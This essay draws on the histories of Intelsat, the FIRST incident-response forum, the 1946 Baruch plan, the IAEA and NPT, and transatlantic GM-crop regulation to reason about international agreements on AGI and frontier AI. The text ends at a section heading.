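Hadshar suggests Intelsat as a model for a joint project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match the best human experts at nearly any economically valuable mental work. Hadshar argues that the United States would join only an arrangement that served its interests, and that Intelsat gave it control while giving its allies real influence. Hadshar leaves open whether governments should build AGI together.

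Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) turns the idea into a draft treaty. The nine founders would be the United States, the UK, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would hold 52 percent of the votes. Major decisions, such as whether to release a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the support of two-thirds of the founders. The United States could therefore block any major decision, but it would need at least five other founders to pass one.

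Members would ban frontier training outside the project and hire one or more companies to do the work. Forethought tentatively favours this plan because a single project could slow down when needed to manage risks, and no one country would control the result. Forethought also lists serious drawbacks, including bureaucracy, more opportunities for theft and a dangerous concentration of power.

The draft also copies Intelsat's temporary first agreement. Members would have to settle permanent terms within five years of developing AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. The comparison with Intelsat is probably weakest here. In 1964 the junior partners could wait because they expected to catch up. A country that controlled AGI might move further ahead, which would leave its partners with less bargaining power when they renegotiated. Hadshar accepts that the United States might be less willing to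 trade away later influence if its lead were growing.

To protect the other founders, Forethought proposes giving them switches that could shut down the project's data centres and dividing the encrypted models among them. These protections would have to work against the strongest member, a problem Intelsat never had to solve. But American allies have some leverage they lacked in 1964, because the Netherlands and Taiwan supply essential parts of the chip industry.

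### Computer emergencies

On 2 November 1988 the graduate student Robert Morris released a program that copied itself onto thousands of computers and brought much of the early internet to a halt. Within weeks the US defence research agency that sponsored the network had set up a response team, the CERT Coordination Center, at Carnegie Mellon University. One of its founders later told Communications of the ACM that they had expected many such teams to form and some organisation to coordinate them.

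A second worm infected computers around the world in October 1989 and showed why coordination mattered. Scientists at different sites analysed it separately, and small errors in their analyses hid the fact that they were studying the same program.

The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) dates its founding to 1990. *Trusting Infrastructure* (Slayton and Clarke, 2020) describes a less international start than FIRST does. The new body was called the CERT System, and nine of its eleven members were US government agencies. The other two were the Carnegie Mellon team and the French part of a network for space scientists. Members adopted the name FIRST in 1992 because the old one suggested a system centred on the American team.

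Foreign membership grew slowly. In March 1993, five of 21 teams came from outside the United States, all of them from Europe. In September 1996, 17 of 59 were foreign. Teams from Japan and South Korea joined in 1998, followed by the first South American teams in 2002 and the first African teams in 2010. Houle (2007), in *FIRST*, counted 188 members in 41 countries, and BCS's *Transforming cyber incident response* later reported 442 in 90 countries.

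The American team had a practical reason to help others get started, because people abroad were attacking American networks. Denmark's academic network formed a team in 1991 after two Danish hackers tried to get into NASA's computers. Australian universities formed theirs after hackers used their machines to attack American and European government sites. NASA subsidised Australia's network connection, so the universities feared they could lose research funding if they did not stop the attacks.

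Members had to trust each other with details of unrepaired weaknesses. At first most of them knew one another personally. As the forum grew, they required each applicant to have a sponsor among the existing members and approval from two-thirds of the steering committee. Closed technical meetings, usually followed by dinner, also did much to build trust. In 1997 a task force still warned that trust would be hard to maintain in a larger and more open organisation.

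### Coordination and power

A common explanation for these bodies' early success is that they mostly dealt with coordination problems, in which states gain from using the same rule and then have little reason to abandon it. This fits telegraphy and measurement well, because a country that ignored the common tariff table or used a different metre would mostly have inconvenienced itself.

The explanation leaves open whose rule the others will adopt. In 1991 the political scientist Stephen Krasner argued in *Global Communications and National Power* that this was the main issue in international communications. States usually agreed on which outcomes to avoid but disagreed about which of several workable arrangements to choose, because each favoured different states. The more powerful states generally got their way.

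Power can decide the outcome, as a small change to the earlier example of two incident-reporting formats shows. Suppose State A has such a large market that it gains 2.5 from format X even if State B does not use it.

| | State B picks format X | State B picks format Y |
|---|---|---|
| **State A picks format X** | 3, 2 | 2.5, 0 |
| **State A picks format Y** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

State A now does better with X whatever State B does. State B knows this, so it also chooses X and gets 2 instead of nothing. Both gain from the agreement, but State A gets its preferred format without making a threat, because it has less to lose if they fail to agree.

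Intelsat fits this account closely. The United States set the terms when it had the technology, and the terms changed when its lead was expected to shrink. Krasner also held that where power was very unequal and states disagreed on basic principles, as in radio broadcasting, the stronger states did as they pleased and no common regime formed. In satellites, the United States had less of an advantage than its technology alone would have given it, because it still needed foreign ground stations and radio frequencies allocated by an international vote.

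Keohane (2010), in *Stephen Krasner*, notes that Krasner himself accepted that the argument about power was logically compatible with the view that states create institutions to solve shared problems. Shared problems explain why states wanted a common body, and power explains much about its terms.

Coordination problems can be tied to harder ones, as they were in aviation. In 1910 a dispute about security held up technical rules that delegates had nearly agreed on. Governments made progress in 1919 by letting each state control its own airspace, and in 1944 by leaving commercial routes out of the main agreement.

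A coordination problem does not guarantee early agreement. Medicines regulators, for example, took until 2000 to adopt a common format for applications. A drug company could still sell in three markets by preparing three applications, which was burdensome but bearable. In 1852, by contrast, every international telegram stopped at the border. Early agreement seems most likely when the lack of it causes obvious trouble every day and few people have invested in the existing rules.

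### Where the AI safety institutes fit

The institutes share something with each of these bodies, though seldom the features that gave them their strength.

| Earlier body | What the institutes share with it | What they lack |
|---|---|---|
| Telegraph union | Common methods, with each member in control at home | Direct control of the technology, which private companies build |
| Metre Convention | Comparison of measurements of the same thing | A joint bureau and budget, and a reference value |
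| Aviation conventions | National decisions informed by common technical work | Binding minimum standards and a duty to accept certificates |
| Intelsat | One country with a large technological lead | Joint ownership, voting rules and a duty to renegotiate |
| FIRST | National teams linked within about two years, sharing information voluntarily | Frequent incidents that give every member a reason to help the others |

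The Network's measurement work most resembles the comparisons between national laboratories, with an AI model in place of the steel block. But a steel block hardly changes as it moves between laboratories, whereas developers replace AI models within months. Common units had also existed for more than a century when the laboratories agreed to recognise each other's results.

Krasner's argument also applies to the Network. Its first guidance on testing built on an American draft, and most frontier developers are American. Other members may accept American methods because any common method is better than none, even if they would have preferred to start from their own.

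FIRST is the closest match overall. In both cases, governments reacted to a new danger by founding technical teams with no power over other countries, and the teams formed an international group before their working habits had settled. FIRST's growth from eleven teams to hundreds without a treaty is encouraging, but its members benefited from each other almost at once. For example, a Danish team could stop an attack on an American network and later get a warning from an American team about the next one. The benefits are less even in AI testing, since only a few institutes have access to unreleased frontier models and the rest have much less to offer in return.

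## Atomic energy: the failed plan for international control in 1946

In 1946 the United States proposed an international authority that would control the world's uranium and run its most dangerous nuclear plants. Under the plan, no country would be able to build atomic bombs, and the United States would eventually give up its own. No other country had the bomb yet, although the Soviet Union had begun a crash programme in August 1945.

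Telegraphy and measurement had mostly presented coordination problems, but the bomb presented an unusually hard enforcement problem. The threat of retaliation was less useful than in an ordinary agreement, because a state that secretly built a bomb while the others held back might be too strong to punish.

Governments broadly supported international control at first. In November 1945 the American, British and Canadian leaders declared that there was no adequate defence against atomic weapons and that no nation could keep a monopoly on them. In January 1946 the UN General Assembly voted 47 to 0 to create a commission on atomic energy (*Establishment of a Commission to Deal with the Problems Raised*, 1946).

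### Why inspection alone would fail

Dean Acheson, the US under secretary of state, chaired the committee that prepared an American position. The committee asked five consultants, including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, to study the problem. Their leader, David Lilienthal, ran a public power company. The consultants started from the popular idea of banning the bomb and sending inspectors to check, but unanimously rejected it after seven weeks.

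*A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report, began with the overlap between peaceful and military work. Both need uranium and, for much of the process, the same plants. A government could build a reactor for electricity and later use its plutonium for bombs. A ban on bombs would therefore depend on each government keeping its word, and a government that doubted its rivals would have a reason to cheat before they did.

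Inspectors could not remove those doubts. They would need to watch every stage from the mine to the weapon, and the consultants cited an estimate of 300 inspectors for a single uranium enrichment plant. They would also have to track scientists as well as instruments, which people in any country would resent. Few able scientists would want such dreary work. Inspectors who did no research of their own would soon fail to recognise new kinds of plant.

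Uranium was the only natural material that could sustain a chain reaction, and rich deposits were known in relatively few places, so the consultants instead proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own the uranium and run the mines, the enrichment plants and the reactors that made plutonium. Only the Authority would study atomic explosives.

International ownership would reduce what inspectors had to prove. Suppose a country has fifty uranium mines and one of them secretly supplies a bomb programme. If the mines are national, inspectors must trace the ore from all fifty and show that some of it went to a forbidden use. If only the Authority may mine uranium, any other mine is a violation, whatever its owner intends. Barnard and colleagues called such a violation a "red light".

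The Authority would also do useful research, which would attract good scientists and help it keep up with new dangers. Its plants would be spread among many countries. If a government seized those on its territory, other governments would have clear warning and could take over the plants on theirs. The plan would give other countries time to respond, though a government could still build a bomb.

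Countries and companies would keep the safer activities, such as medical research and small reactors. They could also run power stations on "denatured" fuel, which was supposed to be unusable in a bomb without difficult processing. The consultants thought a country might need two or three years to turn the fuel from one such power station into a few weapons. Denaturing was the weakest technical part of the plan, and Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) note in *International Control of Powerful Technology* that the kind the plan required is not technically possible.

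### Baruch adds punishment and removes the veto

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan, largely because Congress and conservatives trusted him. Baruch kept the Authority but made important changes. In his speech of 14 June 1946, available in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violations and proposed that the five permanent members of the Security Council lose their veto over such punishment. He also allowed the Authority to manage dangerous activities without necessarily owning them, and left open how it would control different types of mine.

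Baruch argued that the world did not have time for a long debate. Once the Authority had built plants in several countries, a government that seized one might have a bomb within twelve months. He also reasonably objected that the veto was unfair, since a state that held one could block the penalty for its own violation.

Critics replied that the veto would make no difference in a real crisis. If a great power broke the treaty, the others would have to decide whether to go to war, whatever the voting rules were. Acheson, columnist Walter Lippmann and Commerce Secretary Henry Wallace all made versions of this argument. Time's *Faces to the Sun* reported that delegates privately called the clause "unrealistic". Baruch had made the clause so prominent that he had little room to compromise.

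### Who would give up what first

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, answered on 19 June with a draft treaty to ban the bomb outright. He restated its terms at the UN Security Council's *Three Hundred and Twenty-First Meeting* (1948). The two plans put the main steps in nearly opposite order.

| | American plan | Soviet plan |
|---|---|---|
| Early | The Authority surveys uranium and thorium in every country | States give up atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months |
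| Middle | The Authority takes over dangerous plants in stages | States pass laws within six months to punish violations |
| Late | The United States stops making bombs and disposes of those it has | Inspection and other controls support the ban |

Under the sequence of steps the Americans proposed, the Soviet Union would have to reveal its resources while the United States still had bombs and could abandon the process. Wallace complained to Truman that the Soviet Union had only two bargaining cards, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium, and that it would have to show both at once. Barnard and colleagues had assured Americans that their country would be in a favourable position if the plan collapsed at any point, which made the plan easier for Washington to accept but harder for Moscow.

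The Soviet sequence of steps would have put the United States at risk instead. The United States would have had to destroy all its atomic weapons within three months of the treaty taking effect, before it had any reliable way to know whether other countries were building their own. In the summer, Gromyko called the importance of inspection "greatly exaggerated", according to Papers Past's *Atomic Energy Control*.

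Smaller alternating steps would not easily have solved the problem. The United States had only 13 bombs even at the end of 1947, but a few were enough to destroy several cities, so giving up half would not have halved the threat. And any list of atomic sites the Soviet Union disclosed could have served as a list of targets. Zaidi and Dafoe treat this as a basic obstacle to arms control, because inspections thorough enough to reassure one side may endanger the other.

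The Soviet position shifted in the autumn. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on Stalin's papers, describes how the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, proposed permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council system, which Stalin approved on 9 November. But a scientific adviser had warned weeks earlier that the Soviet Union looked weak because it seemed to oppose all verification, so the concession may have been mainly for show.

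### The vote and the American law

The UN commission approved a report based on the American plan on 30 December 1946. Ten members voted in favour, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained (Australian delegation to the United Nations, 1946). Gromyko objected that the control system lay outside the Security Council, that the limits on the veto amounted to rewriting the UN Charter, and that a ban should come first. The plan still needed the Security Council's approval, and the Soviet Union could veto it there. OSTI's *International Control*, a US government history, describes the plan as a dead letter by early 1947.

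Meanwhile, the United States had built a national system. On 1 August 1946, seven weeks after Baruch's speech, Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act. The act created a commission to own and run the country's nuclear plants, and kept most of the country's nuclear knowledge secret. It also barred the exchange of information on industrial uses of atomic energy with any other country until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed.

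The law made no exception for Britain or Canada, although British scientists had worked on the American bomb and the wartime leaders had agreed to continue the partnership. Britain decided in January 1947 to build its own bomb and tested one in 1952. Congress did not allow close cooperation with Britain on weapons again until 1958.

The debate over the law also harmed the international effort. Zaidi and Dafoe find that it took up the time of scientists who supported international control and led many Republicans to side with the military on both the law and international control. A supporter of the law could still say that the United States needed some rules while the talks continued, and that secrecy was to end once safeguards worked.

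### Explanations of the failure

The simplest explanation for the plan's failure is that neither government meant to give up the bomb. The evidence is strongest for the Soviet Union, which had made its own bomb a priority ten months before Baruch spoke. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have abandoned it. The American consultants believed in their plan, but by mid-1946 the administration had largely lost hope and was negotiating for propaganda. Many American officials also wanted the bomb to deter the large Soviet army in Europe.

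Mistrust is harder to separate from insincerity, because some of the mistrust was justified. Soviet spies had penetrated the American bomb project, and American generals argued in the late 1940s for attacking the Soviet Union before it had the bomb. The two governments also disagreed over Poland, Germany and Iran.

The Soviet Union had reason to refuse even a sincere offer, because it was behind the United States in the technology and usually outvoted at the UN. One of its scientific advisers expected that any international authority would in practice be American. The ten votes for the American plan can only have strengthened that fear.

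Of the possible decisive causes of the plan's failure, bad design has the least support. Baruch's stand on the veto hurt the negotiations, and a more flexible negotiator might have kept the talks going. But Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that better policymaking alone would probably not have produced an agreement. They think success required a much larger change, such as Stalin's death in 1945, more equal military power, or less conflict between the United States and the Soviet Union in Europe and Asia. They also warn that this is a single case and that historians know much less about the Soviet side.

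Talks with the Soviet Union might have been more likely to succeed if they had started earlier. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the atomic bomb project and start talks before the bomb existed, but they refused. Talks then would at least have come before Stalin's crash programme and before the United States had a monopoly to defend. But Stalin already knew of the project from his spies and might have wanted a bomb anyway, so the case for Bohr's plan is plausible at best.

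### The narrower agreements that followed

The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, and the UN commission was dissolved in 1952. President Eisenhower made the next American proposal, which was far less ambitious, in his "Atoms for Peace" speech of December 1953. He suggested that governments contribute nuclear material to an international agency for peaceful use. The IAEA opened in 1957 to promote nuclear technology and check that states did not divert it to weapons.

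The IAEA relies on inspection, which the consultants of 1946 thought inadequate by itself. It does not own the world's uranium or run the world's reactors, and at first it checked only the plants and materials that states agreed to submit.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 greatly broadened those checks. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear material. In return, the treaty promised them access to peaceful nuclear technology. The five states that had tested a bomb before 1967 could keep their weapons but agreed to negotiate disarmament in good faith.

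The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) accepted an inequality that the 1946 plan was supposed to end. Boudreaux and colleagues, reviewed in Hatz (2025), *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, argue that the NPT became possible only once the superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to keep the bomb from spreading. Their argument supports the view that the superpowers' unequal positions mattered in 1946.

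IAEA inspectors rely partly on accounting. They calculate

material unaccounted for = opening stock + deliveries − shipments − closing stock.

At a plant that handles 800 kg of plutonium a year, a 1 percent measurement error is 8 kg, the amount the IAEA treats as potentially enough for one bomb. A bomb's worth of material could therefore go missing without showing up in the accounts, so inspectors also need cameras, seals and frequent visits.

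The worst failures involved activities that the system did not cover. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, and exporting countries responded by coordinating their export controls. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors found that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme while the IAEA was checking its declared material. In 1997 the IAEA adopted a model agreement that lets inspectors visit undeclared places and take environmental samples, but each state decides whether to accept it. North Korea left the NPT in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

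Nine countries now have nuclear weapons, far fewer than could build them. The treaty and its inspections are probably part of the reason, but so are American security guarantees and the cost of a weapons programme, and nobody has convincingly separated their effects.

### The nuclear comparison in AI governance

Hatz found 43 works that use nuclear cases to draw lessons for AI. Some writers propose an agency like the IAEA or a treaty like the NPT. Emery-Xu and colleagues revive the 1946 idea of international control, while others cite the Baruch Plan's failure as a warning against proposals that would lock in one country's lead.

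Critics object that the two technologies are too different, especially in these respects:

| | Nuclear technology | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Materials | Uranium is essential, and radiation helps inspectors find it | Advanced chips are essential for now, but they are harder to detect, and anyone who obtains a trained model can copy it |
| Ownership | Governments controlled it in the early decades | Private companies lead development |
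| Verification | Inspectors can count material and visit plants | Software changes quickly, and the same chips serve harmless and dangerous uses |

AI chips are more comparable to nuclear materials than critics sometimes allow. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* notes that many steps in the chip supply chain depend on one to three companies, whereas each export-controlled nuclear good has 6 to 59 manufacturers. It proposes that only countries with certified AI regulation should be allowed to import the most advanced chips. Auditors could also send random chips a coded challenge, and a late reply might reveal an undeclared training run.

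This proposal depends on the most capable models continuing to need vast numbers of chips. Better algorithms, or training spread over many small sites, would weaken it. Controls on chips also do little about a model that has already been stolen or released. Unlike a stolen bomb, a stolen model can be copied and run wherever there is enough hardware.

Private ownership of AI laboratories makes the 1946 plan harder to copy. The United States could offer to hand over its nuclear plants to an international authority because it owned them. To make the same offer with its country's AI laboratories, a government would first have to take them from their shareholders or regulate them so strictly that ownership mattered little.

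There is also less agreement about the danger of AI than there was about atomic weapons in 1946, when the destruction of Hiroshima was well known and governments still could not agree on control. Zaidi and Dafoe add that extra nuclear weapons bring little advantage once a country can survive an attack and retaliate, while no similar limit is yet visible for AI. If AI has no such limit, states may find it harder to reach the kind of balance that made the NPT possible.

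Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful without being close. It can supply concepts such as deterrence, show what is unlikely to work, and make ambitious proposals easier to discuss. These are good reasons to study nuclear history but weak reasons to copy nuclear institutions. The "red light" seems the 1946 idea most likely to transfer to AI. If states agreed that nobody could run a very large AI data centre without a licence, running an unlicensed one would itself be a violation, and inspectors would not need to prove what its owner meant to train there.

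## The argument that waiting makes agreement harder

The atomic energy plan of 1946 came early and still failed, so an early start does not guarantee agreement. The case for starting early is that a late start is usually worse, because separate national rules become harder to replace every year. Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. A technology's harms or markets cross borders, so states would gain from a common rule.
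2. States that regulate separately will choose different rules.
3. The differences harden as firms, officials and voters invest in them.
4. A common rule therefore costs least at the start.

The history of genetically modified (GM) crops provides a test of this argument spanning several decades. Governments discussed the crops' safety before any company sold them, yet the United States and Europe still ended up with incompatible rules.

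### Cross-border harms and different rules

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) lists three reasons why researchers prefer international agreements on AI to domestic regulation. The supply chain for AI hardware is global, so checking compliance will probably require cooperation. Harms spread beyond the country that caused them. Competing states may neglect safety. European lawmakers had similar worries about GM crops. The preamble to the European Union's 1990 directive warns that living organisms may reproduce, cross frontiers and have irreversible effects.

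A sceptic can answer that border controls often let each state keep the rules its own people prefer, though this works only if officials and buyers can tell what is crossing the border. Swedes who dislike GM food, for example, can avoid it without stopping Americans from eating it, provided they can identify it in imports. In 1996 GM beans made up about 2 percent of the American soya harvest, and exporters did not keep them separate. Unilever's German division cancelled an order for 650,000 tonnes of soya unless the supplier could guarantee that it contained no GM beans.

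AI models are even harder to stop at a border, because people can use them over the internet or copy their files. The case for a common rule is much weaker where the effects stay local. If a city uses AI to allocate school places, for example, foreign governments have little at stake.

Although governments copy each other and might separately arrive at similar rules, rules with similar wording can differ greatly in what they cover. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. President Biden's 2023 executive order set its reporting threshold at 10²⁶. A model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations would have exceeded the European threshold but not the American one.

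Some such differences come from disagreement about where the danger begins rather than from national habits. Scholefield and colleagues found that proposals for international agreements set their thresholds anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a 10,000-fold range, even though nobody drafting them had regulators or voters to protect. Early talks would have to settle that disagreement too.

### How differences harden

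Political scientists call it path dependence when early choices become harder to reverse. *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (Pierson, 2000) uses the term for processes in which each step along a path makes another step in the same direction more likely, because switching to an alternative keeps getting harder.

Pierson illustrates the idea with an urn that holds one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats until the urn is full. If the first ball is red, the chance of red on the next draw rises from 1/2 to 2/3, and a second red raises it to 3/4. Once the urn holds 1,000 balls, one more draw changes the mix by about a tenth of a percentage point at most. Almost any final mix is possible, and the early draws largely determine which one results.

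Compliance costs can give companies a reason to defend existing rules. Suppose a company has spent $5 million on meeting rule A. Moving to rule B would cost another $5 million, while staying with A would cost nothing more. The company's reason to defend A is this cost of switching, since it cannot recover the first $5 million under either rule. Pierson avoids the term "sunk costs" because it suggests that past spending should not matter, when the investment is still saving the company money.

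Officials also become good at the reviews the rule requires, and law firms and laboratories train staff to help companies pass them. The rule becomes more useful to each organisation as more of them work with it. Companies that expect the rule to last plan around it, which helps it last.

Governments can add to these effects because they make rules that others must obey. A group that gains influence under one set of rules may use that influence to write more rules in its own favour. A company that has already won approval may like a demanding approval procedure because it keeps out new rivals.

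Voters' views are often the hardest to change. Pierson notes that people tend to absorb information that confirms what they believe and filter out the rest, and that policies can shape their political identities. In 1998 Monsanto, the main American supplier of GM seeds, ran an advertising campaign in Britain to improve its image. The share of British consumers surveyed who had a negative opinion of GM organisms rose from 44 percent before the campaign to 51 percent afterwards.

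The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis doubt that path dependence causes much avoidable harm. They argue that if people can see that another option is better in the long run, investors can profit by paying for the switch. If nobody could have known this at the time, the original choice was not really a mistake. Pierson replies that this argument applies poorly to politics. Nobody can patent a better institution or raise venture capital for it, and a bad regulator seldom faces a competitor that could replace it. Politicians also tend to think short term, and most political institutions make existing rules hard to change.

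Bad rules can survive for the reason given in that reply, but some rules disappear quickly. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it. Few companies had built much around its reporting threshold, and revoking the order required no legislative vote.

### When agreement stops paying

A small model shows how rising costs could prevent an agreement. Suppose two states start with different rules, and either rule would serve as the common one. A common rule is worth 2 a year to each state, and the technology will matter for ten years. If the states wait t years, the one that changes its rule pays a one-off cost of 3t, and both then have the common rule for the remaining 10 − t years.

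The state that changes its rule gains

2(10 − t) − 3t = 20 − 5t,

which is above zero only if t is less than 4. It will therefore change without help only before year 4. The other state gains 2(10 − t) and pays nothing, so together they gain

4(10 − t) − 3t = 40 − 7t,

which is above zero until t = 40/7, or about 5.7 years.

| Years apart | State that changes | Other state | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
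| 0 | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| 2 | 10 | 16 | 26 |
| 4 | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| 5 | −5 | 10 | 5 |
| 6 | −10 | 8 | −2 |

In year 5 the state that changes would lose 5 and the other would gain 10. Any compensation worth between 5 and 10, in money or trade concessions, would leave both better off. After about 5.7 years no compensation could do this, because the total cost exceeds the total benefit and the gap keeps growing.

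The model leaves out several things that could make agreement harder. Each state would prefer the other to change, so both may hold out while the cost rises. Compensation may also go to a government while the companies that must rebuild their systems get nothing.

Other omissions make the deadlines look too strict. Switching costs may level off or fall as companies replace old equipment. If the technology mattered for 30 years instead of ten, the two deadlines would also be later, at year 12 and about year 17.

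The model's most important omission is learning. Suppose three years of experience would let the states write a better rule, worth 4 a year to each instead of 2. Agreeing in year 3 would then give them 8 × 7 − 9 = 47 between them, more than the 40 from agreeing at once. The model makes waiting look bad partly because it assumes the states already know which rule they need. In 1980, David Collingridge identified the difficulty of knowing this in advance.

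### GM crops from Asilomar to the trade ruling

In February 1975, biologists met at Asilomar in California and agreed on safety guidelines for laboratory work with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources. The US government introduced rules for federally funded laboratories the following year. Farmers did not grow genetically modified crops commercially until about two decades after the meeting.

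When governments turned to crops in the 1980s, officials in Washington and Brussels were divided along similar lines. Lynch and Vogel (2001), in *The Regulation of GMOs in Europe and the United States*, describe how the US Environmental Protection Agency wanted new risk assessments for GM organisms, while the agriculture department, the FDA and the White House science office preferred to judge only the finished product. The White House took control of the policymaking, and the product-based approach prevailed. The Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology* (1986) concluded that existing laws were mostly adequate. Under this approach, regulators assess a GM tomato in roughly the same way as any other tomato.

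The environment directorate in Brussels led the drafting of the 1990 directive, over the research directorate's strong objections. The directive regulated organisms according to the process that produced them. A company needed separate approvals to run field trials and to sell its product. Each member state could object to a sale, or provisionally ban an approved product if it had justifiable reasons to think the product was dangerous.

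The difference had little effect on trade until American farmers began exporting GM soya and maize in 1996. The American share of Europe's maize imports fell from 86 percent in 1995 to 12 percent in 1999. Lynch and Vogel attribute this largely to the EU having approved only four GM varieties of maize, while the US had approved eleven. They cite an estimate of $200 million a year in lost American maize exports.

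Governments did agree on a treaty, the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety, in January 2000. It lets a country refuse imports of living GM organisms even when the scientific evidence of harm is incomplete. The treaty gave Europe's approach international support, but it didn't settle the dispute because the United States never joined.

The United States, Canada and Argentina brought a WTO case against the EU over GM crops in 2003. Three years later, the panel found that the EU had applied a general moratorium on approvals from June 1999 to August 2003 (WTO, 2006). According to the American Society of International Law's *The WTO Panel on the EC-Biotech Dispute Releases Its Final Report*, the panel objected to "undue delay" and to national bans that lacked a risk assessment. The panel did not decide whether GM crops were safe or whether the European approval law was legal. It also declined to apply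 the Cartagena Protocol because none of the three complainants was a party to it.

Mark Pollack and Gregory Shaffer, who wrote a book on the dispute, summarise it in Opinio Juris' *The Interaction of International and Domestic Law* (2010). They found few signs that the two systems were converging. Each side had tried to export its own standards and taken its case to whichever international body seemed most favourable. Pollack and Shaffer concluded that the differences were by then strongly path-dependent.

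The hardening came mainly from resistance among consumers, campaign groups, retailers and some national governments. The usual explanation, that producers sought protection, does not fit this case. Lynch and Vogel found little evidence that European farmers gained from the restrictions, which raised the price of animal feed, and European biotechnology companies had wanted looser rules from the outset.

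### Whether earlier talks would have prevented the split

Governments did talk early about how to oversee GM organisms. In the summer of 1986, the United States used its framework to call on nations to harmonise their oversight as far as possible. Three weeks later the members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, adopted the *Recommendation of the Council concerning Safety Considerations for Applications of Recombinant DNA* (1986). They agreed to share information and to review the risks of GM organisms case by case before their release.

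The same text called general international guidelines for agriculture "premature" and stated that there was "no scientific basis for specific legislation" on these organisms. Four years later the European Community, most of whose members belonged to the OECD, adopted such legislation. The early talks had produced a text that governments could ignore and had put off the question that later caused the trouble.

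One explanation is that Americans and Europeans wanted different things from the start. Lynch and Vogel report two sets of surveys, one on whether genetic engineering was a serious health hazard (1995) and one on whether it was a serious risk in food (late 1990s).

| Share who said yes | 1995 | Late 1990s |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 21% | 14% |
| United Kingdom | 39% | 39% |
| Germany | 57% | 50% |
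| Austria | 60% | 69% |
| Sweden | 85% | 65% |

Attitudes did differ, but the gap cannot show that values caused the split, because even the first survey came five years after the European directive. British opinion in 1995 was also much closer to American opinion than to Swedish opinion. The figures do not clearly show that views hardened either. The gap with the United States grew in Austria and Britain, stayed the same in Germany and shrank in Sweden, and any comparison is rough because the question changed.

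A fixed cultural difference is also hard to reconcile with earlier history. The American Institute for Contemporary German Studies (AICGS 2013) points out that the United States led in regulating health and environmental risks in the 1970s and 1980s, and that Europe became stricter only in the 1990s. For example, American regulators had banned two pesticides that Britain allowed on the same evidence.

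Pollack and Shaffer conclude that the split was not inevitable. In their account, interest groups used existing cultural and institutional differences, and the European food scandals of the 1990s helped them. *Seeds, food and trade wars* similarly finds only a tenuous link between public opinion and the WTO case, and considers interest groups a more likely cause.

A binding agreement in the late 1980s might therefore have changed the outcome. At that time, officials within each government still disagreed, no exports were at stake, and few voters were paying attention. Pollack and Shaffer find that officials can search jointly for the best policy only under restrictive conditions, and that intense politics and conflicts over who bears the costs destroy those conditions. The conditions were closer to being met before 1996 than afterwards. The record up to 2010 gives little support to the later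 argument in *European Responses to Biotechnology*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, that more dialogue could still close the gap.

Europe's own experience suggests that an early treaty might not have held. The European Union adopted its directive partly because member states had different rules "in effect or in preparation" that could obstruct trade. They followed the argument for early agreement and got a common law with a shared procedure, but they still disagreed about the risk. According to *Division of Powers between the EU and the Member States*, the EU approved no new GM organism for several years after 1998 because five member states opposed it.

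Governments would probably have had more success with narrower measures, such as common tests for GM material and a system for keeping GM and ordinary grain apart. They could have set these up before 1996 without agreeing on whether people should eat the crops.

### Late convergence and the pull of a large market

Rules can also converge after decades apart, as they did in medicines. The EU has recently moved part of the way towards the American approach to crops. The European Commission's *New Genomic Techniques (NGTs)* describes rules, adopted on 17 June 2026, for plants produced by newer and more precise methods. Once officials have verified that a plant's genetic changes could also have arisen naturally or through conventional breeding, the EU will treat it like a conventional plant.

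According to Osborne Clarke's *EU approves lighter-touch regulation of gene editing in plants* (2026), the EU's new rules shift the basis for regulating gene-edited plants from how breeders made them to their final genetic make-up, which is close to the principle the United States chose in 1986. Most of the rules apply only from 17 July 2028. Plants that tolerate herbicides or produce insecticides do not qualify for the lighter rules, and plants with genes from unrelated species stay under the old law. The EU eased regulation of a new technique but did not revisit the rules that had caused the original dispute.

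The model of rising costs would not have predicted even this much. It wrongly assumes that switching always gets harder, when a new technique can give governments something to regulate that the old dispute only partly covers. But the delay should temper any optimism. The new rules will take effect 38 years after the 1990 directive, and England has meanwhile set up its own system for gene-edited plants, which differs from the EU's.

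A common rule may also spread without any agreement. If a market is large enough and separate versions of a product are expensive, companies may follow that market's rules everywhere. When the market is the EU, the legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this the Brussels effect. Pollack and Shaffer found that American farmers were reluctant to plant new GM crops they feared the EU and other large markets would reject. American officials complained that the European approach was taking hold in other export markets.

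Even so, the effect was partial. By the late 1990s American farmers were growing GM varieties on more than half of their soya land, and they could still sell the crop at home and in countries that accepted it. As with the AI Act, other countries had no vote on the European rules.

### AI rules in late 2026

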